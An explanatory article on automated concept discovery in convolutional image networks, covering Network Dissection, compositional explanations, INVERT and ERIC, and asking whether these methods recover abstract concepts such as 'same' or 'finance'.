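# Automated concept discovery in convolutional networks and whether it recovers abstract concepts

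## Kernels, units and what would count as an abstract concept

A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to process images. A picture passes through a series of layers. Each layer slides small arrays of numbers, called kernels, over the previous layer's output, and the last layer usually gives a score for every category on a list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Training, rather than a programmer, sets the numbers in the kernels. It adjusts them, often over more than a million labelled photographs, so that the scores match the labels more often.

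The result is a working network whose inner parts have no labels. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have built procedures for concept discovery, which try to supply the labels automatically by finding parts of a network's activity that people can name. The hope, according to Räz (2023) in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, is that people who understand a network's inner workings can make sure it does what they want. The labels are often names of textures, colours, shapes and object parts, which has left the impression that convolutional networks represent nothing more abstract. Whether that impression is right depends on the networks, the procedures and what "abstract" means.

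### From a kernel to an activation map

A grey image can be represented as a grid of numbers, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A 3×3 kernel might have −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and 1 down the right. The network places the kernel over the top-left corner of the image, multiplies each of the kernel's nine numbers by the pixel underneath, and adds up the products. The sum is one value of the output. The network then shifts the kernel one pixel to the right and repeats the calculation, row after row.

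```
image              kernel          activation map
0 0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1        -1  0  1        0 3 3 0
0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 1 1 1
```

The sum is 0 over the black area, where every product is zero, and over the white area, where the three −1s cancel the three 1s. It is 3 where the kernel's left column lies on black and its right column on white. The grid of sums is the activation map, and the position of its high values shows where the vertical edge is. The map is a little smaller than the image because the kernel has to fit inside the image, but many networks pad the border with zeros to keep the size constant. If the bright side were on the left, the sum at the edge would be −3. A horizontal edge would give 0 everywhere, since both outer columns of the kernel would cover the same values.

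This kernel is the Prewitt operator, a hand-designed edge detector that Judith Prewitt published in 1970. According to *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023), the early layers of trained networks closely resemble, and sometimes exactly match, edge detectors that engineers designed. A textbook exercise in Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* gives a small example. It starts with a kernel of two random values and trains it to reproduce the output of the edge kernel (1, −1), using only the difference between actual and desired output to correct it. After ten rounds of training, the kernel is roughly (1.04, −0.93).

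A layer has many kernels, and each produces one output channel, or unit, which many papers call a neuron or a filter. The unit usually adds a constant to each sum, then replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The kernel above would therefore respond to dark-to-bright edges and output zero for bright-to-dark ones.

From the second layer on, the input is a stack of activation maps rather than a picture. Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels* explains that a kernel needs as many channels as its input has, so a 3×3 kernel over 64 maps has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. A unit with positive weights on a vertical-edge map and on a neighbouring patch of a horizontal-edge map will respond to corners. By the later layers, a kernel combines several hundred other units, and discovery methods are needed because nobody can tell from its weights what its output stands for.

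A concept need not line up with one unit either. At any one position, a layer with 512 units gives 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per unit. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of units, say 0.6 of one plus 0.8 of another, and it may track a concept more closely than either unit does alone. Räz describes a standard way to find a direction for a concept, which is to collect pictures that show the concept and random pictures that do not, fit the flat boundary that best separates the activity they cause, and take the direction perpendicular to that boundary.

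### How much of the picture reaches a unit

The receptive field is the region of the image that can affect one value in an activation map. For a network with a single path from input to output, Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give its width as

r = 1 + (k₁ − 1) + (k₂ − 1)·s₁ + (k₃ − 1)·s₁·s₂ + …

where k is the width of each layer's kernel and s its stride, the number of steps the kernel moves at a time. Three 3×3 layers with stride 1 give 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7, so each value in the third layer depends on a 7×7 patch. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, preferred such a stack to a single 7×7 kernel because it covers the same patch with 27 weights for every 49, and applies ReLU three times instead of once.

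Their networks also contain max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each 2×2 block of a map and has a stride of 2. Every such step doubles what all later kernels add to the receptive field. For their sixteen-layer network, VGG-16, which has thirteen convolutional layers and 4,224 units in them, the formula gives these figures:

| Block | Convolutional layers | Units per layer | Size of activation map | Receptive field at end of block |
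|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64 | 224×224 | 5×5 |
| 2 | 2 | 128 | 112×112 | 14×14 |
| 3 | 3 | 256 | 56×56 | 40×40 |
| 4 | 3 | 512 | 28×28 | 92×92 |
| 5 | 3 | 512 | 14×14 | 196×196 |

The input is 224 pixels wide, so the last units draw on most of it. In later and deeper networks, the receptive field is wider than the image. Araujo, Norris and Sim list 1,507 pixels for ResNet-152.

These widths somewhat overstate how much of the image influences a unit, because pixels near the centre of the field count for much more than those at its edge. In three stacked 3×3 layers, for example, the number of routes from each pixel to the output runs 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1 along one axis. In two dimensions these counts multiply, so the central pixel has 49 routes, each corner pixel has one, and the middle nine pixels have about half of all 729. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding the Effective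 Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that in many cases the distribution of influence across the field approaches a bell curve. Its width grows only with the square root of the number of layers, while the theoretical field grows in proportion to that number. They call the region with real influence the effective receptive field (Simonyan and Zisserman had used the same phrase for the full 7×7) and found that it starts small in some networks and widens during training.

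A unit in block 1 of VGG-16 cannot detect a face that fills the picture, however it is trained, because its receptive field is too small. A unit in block 5 has a receptive field large enough to cover a whole object, or two objects side by side, but this does not guarantee that it detects them.

### The familiar account

Receptive fields widen with depth, and kernels combine the outputs of earlier units. This suggests what Räz calls a well-known story, in which the first layers respond to edges and colours, the next to textures, later ones to parts, and the last to whole objects. In his example, a network that classifies animals builds eyes, ears and fur out of simpler patterns, then combines these into cats, dogs and cows. The intermediate concepts are emergent, meaning that nobody programmed them in and they are not among the labels.

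Some evidence fits, including the presence of the edge detectors. Räz cites a 2020 study in which Olah and colleagues traced a unit for cars back to units for windows, car bodies and wheels. Räz also cites a 2018 study in which Kim and colleagues identified colours and shapes accurately from early layers, but more complex attributes, such as gender, more accurately from later ones.

However, this account describes a progression from small to large and from simple to complex, which is different from a progression from concrete to abstract. A car is bigger than a wheel and has more parts, but it is no more abstract. Objects, the top level, are also the least surprising to find, since the training labels are object names.

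### Four kinds of abstract concept

Here, a concept counts as abstract if its instances have no common appearance. This can happen for quite different reasons, and a network might capture one kind of abstraction but not another.

A unit for "animal" would have to respond to a heron, a carp, a beetle and a python, which have no outline, covering or colour in common. It would also have to stay near zero for plants, vehicles and furniture. A unit that responds to fur can be mistaken for an animal unit, because it will respond to a large share of the animals in an ordinary photo collection. Pictures of a carp, a beetle and a sheepskin rug can tell the two apart, since a fur unit would respond only to the rug.

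A relation such as "same" or "different" holds between things and is not visible in either one alone. Two identical triangles are an instance of "same", and so are two identical teapots. A teapot and a triangle are an instance of "different", even though each shape also appears in a "same" pair. To count as representing "same", a unit would need to respond to any matching pair, including pairs of shapes absent from training, and not to mismatched pairs made from the same shapes. Both shapes would also have to fall within the part of the unit's receptive field that substantially affects its response.

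Other concepts are defined by function or social meaning. Finance, for example, includes banknotes, trading floors, share-price charts and the brass plate outside a bank, which are related by how people use them. A finance unit would respond to all of these, but not to a leaflet in banknote green or a courthouse with columns like a bank's.

The last case is form-independent identity, which means recognising one individual in any medium. A comic-book character can appear as an actor in costume, a pencil drawing or a written name, and the written name looks nothing like the face. The unit must respond to all three, but not to a different character's name in the same lettering.

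Each of these tests requires a unit to respond to instances of a concept that look unlike each other, and not to respond to things that merely look like instances. A common form of evidence for a unit's label is a handful of the pictures that activate it most strongly. These pictures are relevant only to the first requirement, and often to only a small part of it.

"Abstract" is also a narrower term than "semantic", which research on discovery methods uses freely. A semantic label names something meaningful to people, rather than a stripe or a shade of blue. "Lamp" is a semantic label, but it names a concrete concept. Lamps vary, but many have a bright shade above a thin stem, and a unit that responds to that arrangement will detect many lamps. Counting units with semantic labels, as Network Dissection does by matching each unit to a list of labelled concepts, therefore doesn't show how many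 units represent abstract concepts.

### When a unit represents a concept

Responding to the right pictures is still not enough by Freiesleben's standard. Freiesleben, a philosopher at Tübingen, starts from two jobs that a concept does for the person who has it. It sorts things into those it applies to and those it does not, and it makes tasks possible: a child who has learned addition can solve sums she has never met. From these he draws two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if

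- that part is active when the model receives instances of the concept (coactivation), and
- removing or manipulating that part takes away or changes the role of the concept in the model's predictions (functional role).

A part that represented addition would be active whenever the network added numbers, and removing it would make the network fail at sums it could do before.

The functional condition matters most, because a unit can be active alongside something without affecting the output. Freiesleben accepts that networks learn some human concepts. He thinks they also learn concepts that people do not use, such as a weave of pixels typical of sweaters, and he points to classifiers that call a panda a gibbon after a change in the pixels too slight for people to notice. He doubts that single units represent the human concepts. Many of the proposed units coactivate only weakly, and switching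 units off usually does little damage in the ablation experiments he reviews.

Freiesleben's conditions need some care when the concept is abstract. Read literally, the coactivation condition would admit a unit that is always active, so it must also require the unit to be inactive when the concept is absent. The functional condition assumes that the concept is relevant to the network's predictions. A classifier trained on a thousand object names has no output for "finance" and never has to decide whether two things are the same. If someone switched off a finance unit in such a network, any damage would appear as slightly worse scores for a few related objects, and finding no damage would be weak evidence that the unit meant nothing. Redundancy also weakens the test. If thirty units carry a concept, removing one may have little effect, even though the thirty together would pass. Freiesleben's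 definition allows for this because a "part" can be any combination of a model's components, including a direction.

Räz, a philosopher at Bern, takes a more favourable view of the discovery methods. He requires less of a concept, since he thinks having one means having certain abilities, with no need for mental states. He also separates a concept's extension, the things that fall under it, from its meaning, which in a network consists of links with other concepts (a cat is an animal, usually with fur and four legs). His best evidence for those links is a network trained to name scenes, with "hangar" and "airfield" among its labels, that developed units that respond to airplanes. Airplanes help to identify both scenes, so the training had produced more than a memory of labelled examples.

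Saying which concept a unit has is harder, Räz argues, because all the methods he reviews specify or detect a concept through a limited set of instances, and any such set fits more than one concept. For example, the region that people call a plane is also a shiny tube with horizontal bars. This is a version of Quine's problem about the indeterminacy of reference. If the method chooses from a fixed list of labels, even the best match may be a poor one. Freiesleben gives a similar example in which basketballs are the only orange things in the example set, so the direction found for "basketball" may really be the direction for "orange". Räz recommends applying several methods whose faults are independent and trusting the results on which they agree. He also recommends testing the methods on synthetic pictures that have labels for the intermediate concepts too.

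Freiesleben counts Räz among those who find the evidence for concepts in single units compelling. Räz's own text is milder than that and closer to Freiesleben's view. Räz writes that individual neurons are not the only place where networks represent concepts, that the representation can spread over several layers, and that detection is for now unreliable.

The indeterminacy is a more serious problem for abstract concepts. If a unit labelled "plane" really detects tubes, its label is somewhat off. But a unit that responds to fur, feathers and scales might detect animals or just those three coverings. Most photographs of animals won't settle which, but one of a frog would, because a frog has none of these coverings.

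### Buckner's account of abstraction

One reason to take such a list seriously is Buckner's (2018) argument, in *Empiricism without Magic*, that convolutional networks perform a real form of abstraction and that this abstraction solves a puzzle left by John Locke. The general idea of a triangle has to cover equilateral, right-angled and scalene triangles, though no triangle can be all three. Locke wrote that the idea must be "all and none of these at once", and Berkeley ridiculed him for it.

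Buckner's answer is to treat each picture as a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together. If similarity is judged by raw appearance, a cat seen from the front may lie nearer to a dog seen from the front than to a cat seen from behind. The regions for "cat" and "dog" are tangled like sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, an image he takes from neuroscience. Each layer of the network transforms the space a little, until the regions are separate. The general idea of a triangle is then a whole region of the transformed space that includes every sort of triangle, rather than a picture of any one.

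On Buckner's account, kernels respond to a feature in particular positions and orientations, and pooling passes on the strongest nearby response while dropping the detail of exactly where or how the feature appeared. Repeated over many layers, this removes what vision researchers call nuisance variation, such as differences in size, position and rotation. Buckner calls the process transformational abstraction. By his definition, one format is more abstract than another, relative to a range of classification tasks, if it tolerates more of the nuisance variation that those tasks involve. His test case was the chair, the hardest of twenty categories in a 2012 image-labelling contest. By the time he wrote, networks could label chairs with 50 to 70 per cent accuracy. He claims only that networks form category representations of this kind, and he leaves aside concepts in the stricter philosophical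 sense, which involve shared standards of correctness.

By that definition, "chair" is already abstract, and "lamp" is slightly abstract too. This is a lower bar than requiring that a concept's instances have no common look. Buckner claims that the mechanism succeeds for "mid-range" categories but leaves open whether it can handle number, because recognising that a set has four members means giving the same answer however they are arranged, and it is unclear how convolution and pooling could be made to check that. "Same" and "different" plausibly raise this difficulty too, since the answer must not change when the shapes are changed in a way that preserves the match.

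Buckner extends his mechanism to any variation that can be mapped onto geometric dimensions, which is how he explains the success of convolutional networks at the board game Go. The other kinds of abstract concept face a different obstacle, because no shift or rotation turns a face into a written name, or a banknote into a trading floor. A network could connect such pairs only by association, through a late kernel with positive weights on both a unit for the face and a unit for the name. A kernel's arithmetic allows this, but the network would need training that rewards the same response to both, and photographs with labels like "tabby cat" provide very little of it.

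## Matching each unit to a list of labelled concepts

A simple way to find out what a unit responds to is to show people the pictures that activate it most and ask what those pictures have in common. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, did this for two networks of identical design. One had learned to name objects from ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The other had learned to name scenes, such as "bedroom" and "art gallery", from 2.4 million photographs in the Places collection.

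Crowdworkers saw the 60 images that activated each unit most strongly, with the responsible region highlighted. They described the common theme, marked the images that did not fit, and assigned the theme to one of six types: simple elements and colours, textures and materials, surfaces, object parts, objects, or scenes. A label counted if more than 75% of the images fitted it, and about 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. Units in the early layers mostly responded to lines and colours, while those in the later layers responded more often to objects and scenes. The scene network had more units that responded to objects than the object network did, although it was trained without object labels.

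Its last convolutional layer has 256 units. Fifteen of them detected buildings, nine detected people and six detected lamps, each lamp unit favouring a particular type of lamp. Zhou and colleagues investigated why the network had developed detectors for these objects and not others. The number of units for an object correlated at 0.54 with how common the object was in photographs of scenes, but at 0.84 with how often it was the best clue to which scene a photograph showed. Training had apparently produced units for whatever helped with the task. The other 115 units did not detect objects, and the researchers left open whether textures or parts also contribute to how the network represents a scene.

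They also measured how much of the image each unit used, by covering small patches and recording how much the activation changed. In the last convolutional layer, the theoretical receptive field was 195 pixels wide, but the region that affected the activation averaged about 72 pixels wide. A region that size can hold a lamp or a face in the distance, but rarely a whole room.

### Network Dissection

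Asking people about every unit is too slow for large networks, so *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the crowdworkers with a fixed list of concepts. Its dataset, Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"), combines five image collections in which people had already named what the pictures contained, usually outlining each thing, with colour names added by a program.

| Category | Labels | Average images per label |
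|---|---|---|
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The list has 1,197 different labels. The rows add up to more, presumably because some words belong to two categories. Each label comes with a mask that marks the pixels where the concept is present. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "black", "leg" and "cat". Scene and texture labels cover the whole picture.

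The procedure for one unit is as follows:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the value that only 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the image, filling in the values between the original points by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map exceeds the value from step 2. These pixels form the unit's own mask.
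5. Compare this mask with the mask of each concept, and choose the concept with the best match.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures how well a unit matches a concept. It is the number of pixels that both masks cover divided by the number that at least one of them covers, with both numbers totalled over all images that have a label of the relevant category. A unit counts as a detector for the concept with which it has the highest IoU, if that IoU is above 0.04.

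Suppose that a unit marks 100 pixels, that the concept "lamp" covers 1,000, and that 45 pixels belong to both. The union is 100 + 1,000 − 45 = 1,055 pixels, so the IoU is 45/1,055, or about 0.043. The unit counts as a lamp detector, although 55% of the pixels it marks are not lamp pixels and it misses more than 95% of the lamp pixels.

To summarise a layer, Bau and colleagues counted its unique detectors, meaning the number of different concepts that have at least one detector.

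### What the labels are in each layer

Network Dissection's labels need checking against human judgment. For AlexNet, a 2012 design with five convolutional layers, here trained on Places, the researchers first identified the units for which people could agree on a description. Raters then saw 15 top images for each of these units, with the active patches highlighted, and said whether the automatic label described most of them. A longer paper by the same group, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, breaks the units down by type of concept:

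| Layer | Units people could interpret | Colour, texture or material | Part | Object | Scene | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 55 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 100 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 110 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 100 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 43 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 71% |

In the last layer, 59% of the interpretable units are object units and only 22% respond to a colour, texture or material, so the claim that convolutional networks detect only shapes and textures is too strong for a network like this one. The texture labels there are also less trustworthy, since raters accepted 39% of them in conv5, compared with 75% of the labels on object units.

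The acceptance rates leave out the units that people could not interpret. If those are included, raters accepted the labels of about 54% of all conv5 units and about 22% of all conv1 units. Bau and colleagues attribute the low figure for conv1 to Broden, whose colours and textures describe only a minority of those units well.

Broden also has no category for shapes, so a unit that responds to a certain outline can only be labelled with something that has that outline or a texture that resembles it. For one unit in conv4, people wrote "horizontal lines" and the method assigned "crosswalk". In GoogLeNet, another network, one unit responds to jets but also to white ellipsoids. A unit with an object label may actually respond to a shape, so the count of object units is an upper limit on how many respond to objects as such.

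### Rotating the units

Labelling a single unit is useful only if single units are easier to interpret than random mixtures of units. Earlier work had suggested that random mixtures were just as easy to interpret. Bau and colleagues tested this on the 256 units of conv5 by applying a random rotation, which replaces the units with 256 random directions, each a weighted mixture of all the units. The rotation loses no information, because reversing it restores the original values.

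The rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. The number would have stayed about the same if concepts were equally easy to find in every direction. In the longer paper, Zhou and colleagues retrained the network's final layers on rotated and unrotated activity, and the network named scenes with 51.7% and 51.9% accuracy, respectively. A network can therefore lose most of its nameable units with almost no loss of accuracy at its task.

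This is good evidence that single units are better candidates for labels than random directions. It does not show whether a direction chosen to fit a particular concept would match that concept better than any single unit.

### Is 0.04 too low?

Freiesleben finds the cut-off surprisingly low and notes that the researchers do not justify it. He points out that even their best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit, while up to 37 units share the label "airplane".

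Bau and colleagues write that a different cut-off changes how many detectors each network has, but that "relative orderings remain stable". They give no figures for this. Even if it is true, it supports only comparisons between networks, because a ranking of networks can be stable while many of the individual labels are wrong.

How lenient the cut-off is depends on the size of the concept. By construction, a unit marks 0.5% of all pixels. If it is equally active in the images that count towards a given label, the requirement works out like this:

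| Share of pixels the concept covers | Highest possible IoU | Share of the unit's response that must fall on the concept | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 8% | 0.5% |
| 2.5% | 0.20 | 23% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 42% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 81% | 10% |
| 12.5% | 0.04 | 100% | 12.5% |

Freiesleben is right about small concepts, since a unit can pass as a detector for one even when more than 90% of its response falls outside the concept. But a low IoU does not always mean a poor match, because a unit that responds only to a large concept cannot cover much of it. The required overlap is also at least eight times what chance would produce, whatever the size of the concept. That margin is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the method picks the best of 1,197 labels, and some random mixtures of units still passed in the rotation test.

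The procedure is biased against very broad concepts, because the cut-off means that no unit can count as a detector for a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels. If Broden had a label "indoors" that covered half of all pixels, a unit that responded only to indoor scenes would score no more than 0.01.

The 0.5% threshold matters for the same reason. A unit that marks more pixels can cover more of a large patch of colour or texture, so a looser activation threshold would probably yield more colour and texture labels. The proportion of "texture units" in a network may therefore depend partly on the settings.

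### The effect of the training task

Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks of the same design trained on objects, probably because a scene contains several objects and recognising them helps to identify the scene. Deeper networks generally had more unique detectors, with ResNet having the most and AlexNet the fewest.

The researchers also examined networks with self-supervised training, in which the task comes from the images or videos themselves instead of human labels. One network had to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, and another had to predict the sound that went with a video frame. These networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to grey pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. The sound and puzzle networks did develop some detectors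 for objects and parts, including people's heads.

All these networks date from 2017 or earlier, so the comparison is no guide to newer self-supervised methods. It does show that networks with the same architecture can differ in whether they mostly detect textures. A smaller change, training AlexNet without dropout (which switches off random units during training), also led to more texture detectors and fewer object detectors.

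A further experiment gives some idea of what the units have in common beneath their labels. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet and continued its training on Places. Of the 256 units in conv5, 139 kept their concept and 117 changed it. One unit that had detected white dogs came to detect waterfalls. The researchers compared the old and new concepts of the 117 units:

| What the old and new concepts shared | Units |
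|---|---|
| Shape | 47 |
| Texture | 31 |
| Colour | 18 |
| Type of object | 13 |
| No clear similarity | 8 |

Of the units that changed, about 80% moved to a concept that looked similar to the old one, and 11% moved to a similar type of object. If a unit for dogs becomes a unit for waterfalls, it was probably at least partly representing something white with a certain texture, even while "dog" was a correct label for it.

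### What the list leaves out

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will not score well if its concept is missing from Broden. When they merged the collections, they ignored positional distinctions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 words they considered too general, such as "machine" as a synonym for "car". Both decisions make the labels cleaner, but they also systematically remove words for relations and broad categories. Broden has no labels for "same" or "different", or for social meanings such as "finance". Some scene labels, such as "dining room", name places by their use, though most dining rooms also look alike.

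Adding words to the list would solve only part of the problem, because every label needs a mask, and a mask requires the concept to have a location in the picture. For "same", an annotator could outline two matching teapots, but a unit that detects teapots would fit that mask just as well. If the annotator instead marked the whole picture as "same", and half the pictures showed matching pairs, the highest possible IoU would again be about 0.01.

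A concept that covers one identity in different forms is easier to label. Someone could outline a character's face in one picture and the character's written name in another, and give both the same label. Broden contains no such labels, so Network Dissection could not have found a unit that matches this kind of concept in any of the networks it examined.

Later methods have loosened these constraints. Some describe units in free-form language. Others keep a list but allow combinations of its entries, or use labels that apply to whole images.

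### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, combine Broden's concepts into logical formulas. Each concept's mask is a grid of ones and zeros, so masks can be combined with OR, AND and NOT. "Water OR river" covers every pixel that has either label, AND keeps only the pixels with both, and NOT swaps a mask's ones and zeros. There are too many formulas to test them all, so the method starts with single concepts, keeps the ten that best match the unit, extends each by one concept, and repeats.

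In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Some rise was guaranteed, because a single label also counts as a formula. But the formulas also corrected misleading labels. Network Dissection labels one unit a "bullring" detector, with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that unit includes pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts, excludes football fields, and reaches 0.17. The unit evidently responds to sports fields in general.

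Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated things. The 88 meaningful units included

- 50 whose concepts are related in meaning, such as kinds of tower or things in a bathroom;
- 28 whose concepts are related only in appearance, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", all of which have vertical rails;
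- 10 that narrow a concept down, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

They describe many of these units as highly abstract, meaning that a unit goes beyond a single entry in the list. Vertical rails and sports fields would not count as abstract if the instances must have no common look, because vertical rails are a local shape and sports fields are mostly flat, open ground with painted lines. The formulas show that units generalise across Broden's labels, often by appearance.

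A formula could in principle reveal an abstract unit. For example, a unit that detects animals might be described as "heron OR carp OR beetle OR python". But a polysemantic unit produces a list of the same form, and the formula doesn't show whether the listed concepts share a common idea. Mu and Andreas had to judge that themselves. A stricter test would check whether the unit also responds to an animal that is not in the formula.

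Mu and Andreas left relations such as ABOVE and BELOW for future work. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) reports that researchers have since added relative position and category hierarchies. Position is the easiest kind of relation for this approach because masks already record where things are, but they don't record whether two things are the same or different.

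La Rosa and Gilpin also examined whether the usual search finds the best formula. They devised an algorithm that is certain to find it, and that can rule out large groups of formulas without scoring them. The usual search had missed the best formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet, another convolutional design. The difference can change how a unit is interpreted. For one unit, the usual search gave "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit detects ball pits outside dining rooms. But Broden has no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing in the data supports that reading. The best formula excludes dining rooms only for flowers.

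However, the gains in IoU were small. For units on which the two searches disagreed, the average rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in the ResNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in the DenseNet. The scores are therefore low mainly because either the list lacks the right concepts or the units do not correspond closely to any concept people would name, rather than because of poor searching. Eight years after the original paper, La Rosa and Gilpin still treat an IoU below 0.04 as a sign that a unit is uninterpretable.

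Two related projects address other limits of the approach. In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) argue that labels based only on the highest activations are incomplete. They divide a unit's activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses masks from a separate segmentation model, so people don't have to draw masks for every concept.

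### Labels for whole images

Masks are unnecessary if each label applies to a whole image. The simplest method of this kind is FilTag, introduced by Nguyen and Weller (2021) in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks by Tagging Filters*. It averages a unit's activation over all images of each class and tags the unit with the classes that score highest. One unit in VGG-16 has the tags "goldfinch", "toucan" and "European fire salamander". The researchers attribute its response to a black and yellow pattern, which is more plausible than a response to animals in general because many other animals are missing from the tags. Another unit has the tags "table lamp", "lampshade" and "yurt", which share a trapezoid outline. FilTag cannot name the pattern, the outline, or parts such as ears and wings, because it can only use class names as labels.

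Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, present a more elaborate method called INVERT. It reduces each activation map to one number, usually the average, and then uses the AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well that number separates images with a concept from images without it. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the unit more than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance. INVERT also combines concepts with AND, OR and NOT.

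INVERT suits broad concepts better than Network Dissection for two reasons. A concept's size no longer limits its score, so a unit for "indoors" could reach an AUC of 1. Its list of concepts is also broader, since Bykov and colleagues added 473 higher-level categories, such as "motor vehicle", to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Broad labels fitted the units less well than narrow ones. The researchers sampled 50 units from a late layer of each of four networks, three of them convolutional. The units generally had their highest AUC for a single class. For one unit in a ResNet-18, "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck" scored 0.96. Among labels that covered at least 1% of the images, the best for this unit scored 0.82. It was a formula built from "public transport" and "motor vehicle" that excluded cars. This is some evidence against units for broad categories, but only in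 networks trained to tell one kind of vehicle from another.

INVERT also includes a test of statistical significance, because Bykov and colleagues worried that the small IoU scores of earlier methods might be due to chance. The test is easy to pass. With 50 images of a class among 50,000, an AUC of about 0.58 is significant at the 5% level, and choosing the best of many labels makes a significant result by chance more likely. A significant result means that the unit has some connection with the concept, but the unit may still be poor at detecting it.

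The researchers measured accuracy on output units, whose correct labels are known. In three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT named 73% to 87% of these units correctly, and Network Dissection named about 19%. This comparison favours INVERT because the units produce a single number, while Network Dissection needs an activation map to compare with a mask. In two networks whose outputs are maps, Network Dissection scored 95% on both, and INVERT scored 99% and 95%.

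A list can mislead badly when the right concept is missing from it. In one of the researchers' examples, INVERT labelled a unit in ResNet-18 "African chameleon", and a user could not have told from the label that it was wrong. When the researchers added 50 pictures with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones to the data, the label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit also had a strong connection to the output for "carton", probably because many of the training pictures of cartons had Chinese watermarks.

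### Kernels as logical symbols

A different approach starts with the role that units play in the network's decisions and names them afterwards. *ERIC* (Townsend, Kasioumis and Inakoshi, 2020) treats each kernel as a symbol that is either true or false. It sums the values in a kernel's activation map and counts the kernel as true for an image if the sum is above its average over the training images. It then builds a decision tree that predicts the network's output from these true and false values, and whose branches serve as rules.

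They applied this to VGG-16 networks trained to distinguish three kinds of road scene. For desert roads, forest roads and streets, the network classified 94.8% of validation images correctly. Twenty-five rules, which used at most 33 of the 512 kernels in the last convolutional layer, classified 89.4% correctly. Across all combinations of scenes, the rules were on average about 10 percentage points less accurate than the networks.

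One rule was LW AND NOT SG → street, where LW and SG are arbitrary names for two kernels. Townsend and colleagues looked at the ten images that activated each kernel most and named LW "crowd" and SG "grass". With those names, the rule classifies a scene as a street if it contains people and no grass. This works when the only alternatives are deserts and forests, though it isn't how a person would define a street. The method assumes that each kernel stands for one concept, and some kernels were hard to name. The researchers called one "grey" and another "TreesMisc", and suggest that the second may have picked up a regularity that people have no word for.

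In terms of Freiesleben's two conditions, ERIC, unlike Network Dissection, provides some evidence about a kernel's functional role. However, a rule that predicts the output is weaker evidence than the effect of removing the kernel. The rule's accuracy also does not support the kernel's label, because the rule would be just as accurate if the kernel labelled "crowd" actually detected vertical shapes in front of walls.

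Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) tried to make the naming more systematic in *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*. For each kernel, they averaged the activation maps of the ten images that activated it most into a "fingerprint" showing where in the picture the kernel tends to respond. This works only if the pictures are aligned, so they used front-facing portraits and chest X-rays. In a network that classified faces as male or female, one kernel's fingerprint lay on the jaw. By comparing the faces that activated it most and least, the researchers concluded that it responded to angular jawbones.

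For the X-rays, the researchers grouped the fingerprints into anatomical regions, such as the area around the heart. In networks that detected fluid around the lungs, 66% of the fingerprints matched no region and went into a group labelled "redundant". A region gives only a location, so the researchers still had to work out from the images what the kernel was detecting there.

In a network for detecting COVID-19, the rules agreed with the network's output on 99.7% of images and were right on 98.6%. One rule relied on a kernel from the "redundant" group. Ngan and colleagues found that this kernel tracked how grey the image was, which has no medical significance. The COVID-19 images and the healthy ones came from different collections, so the kernel may have learned a difference in image quality.

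## Describing each unit in free language

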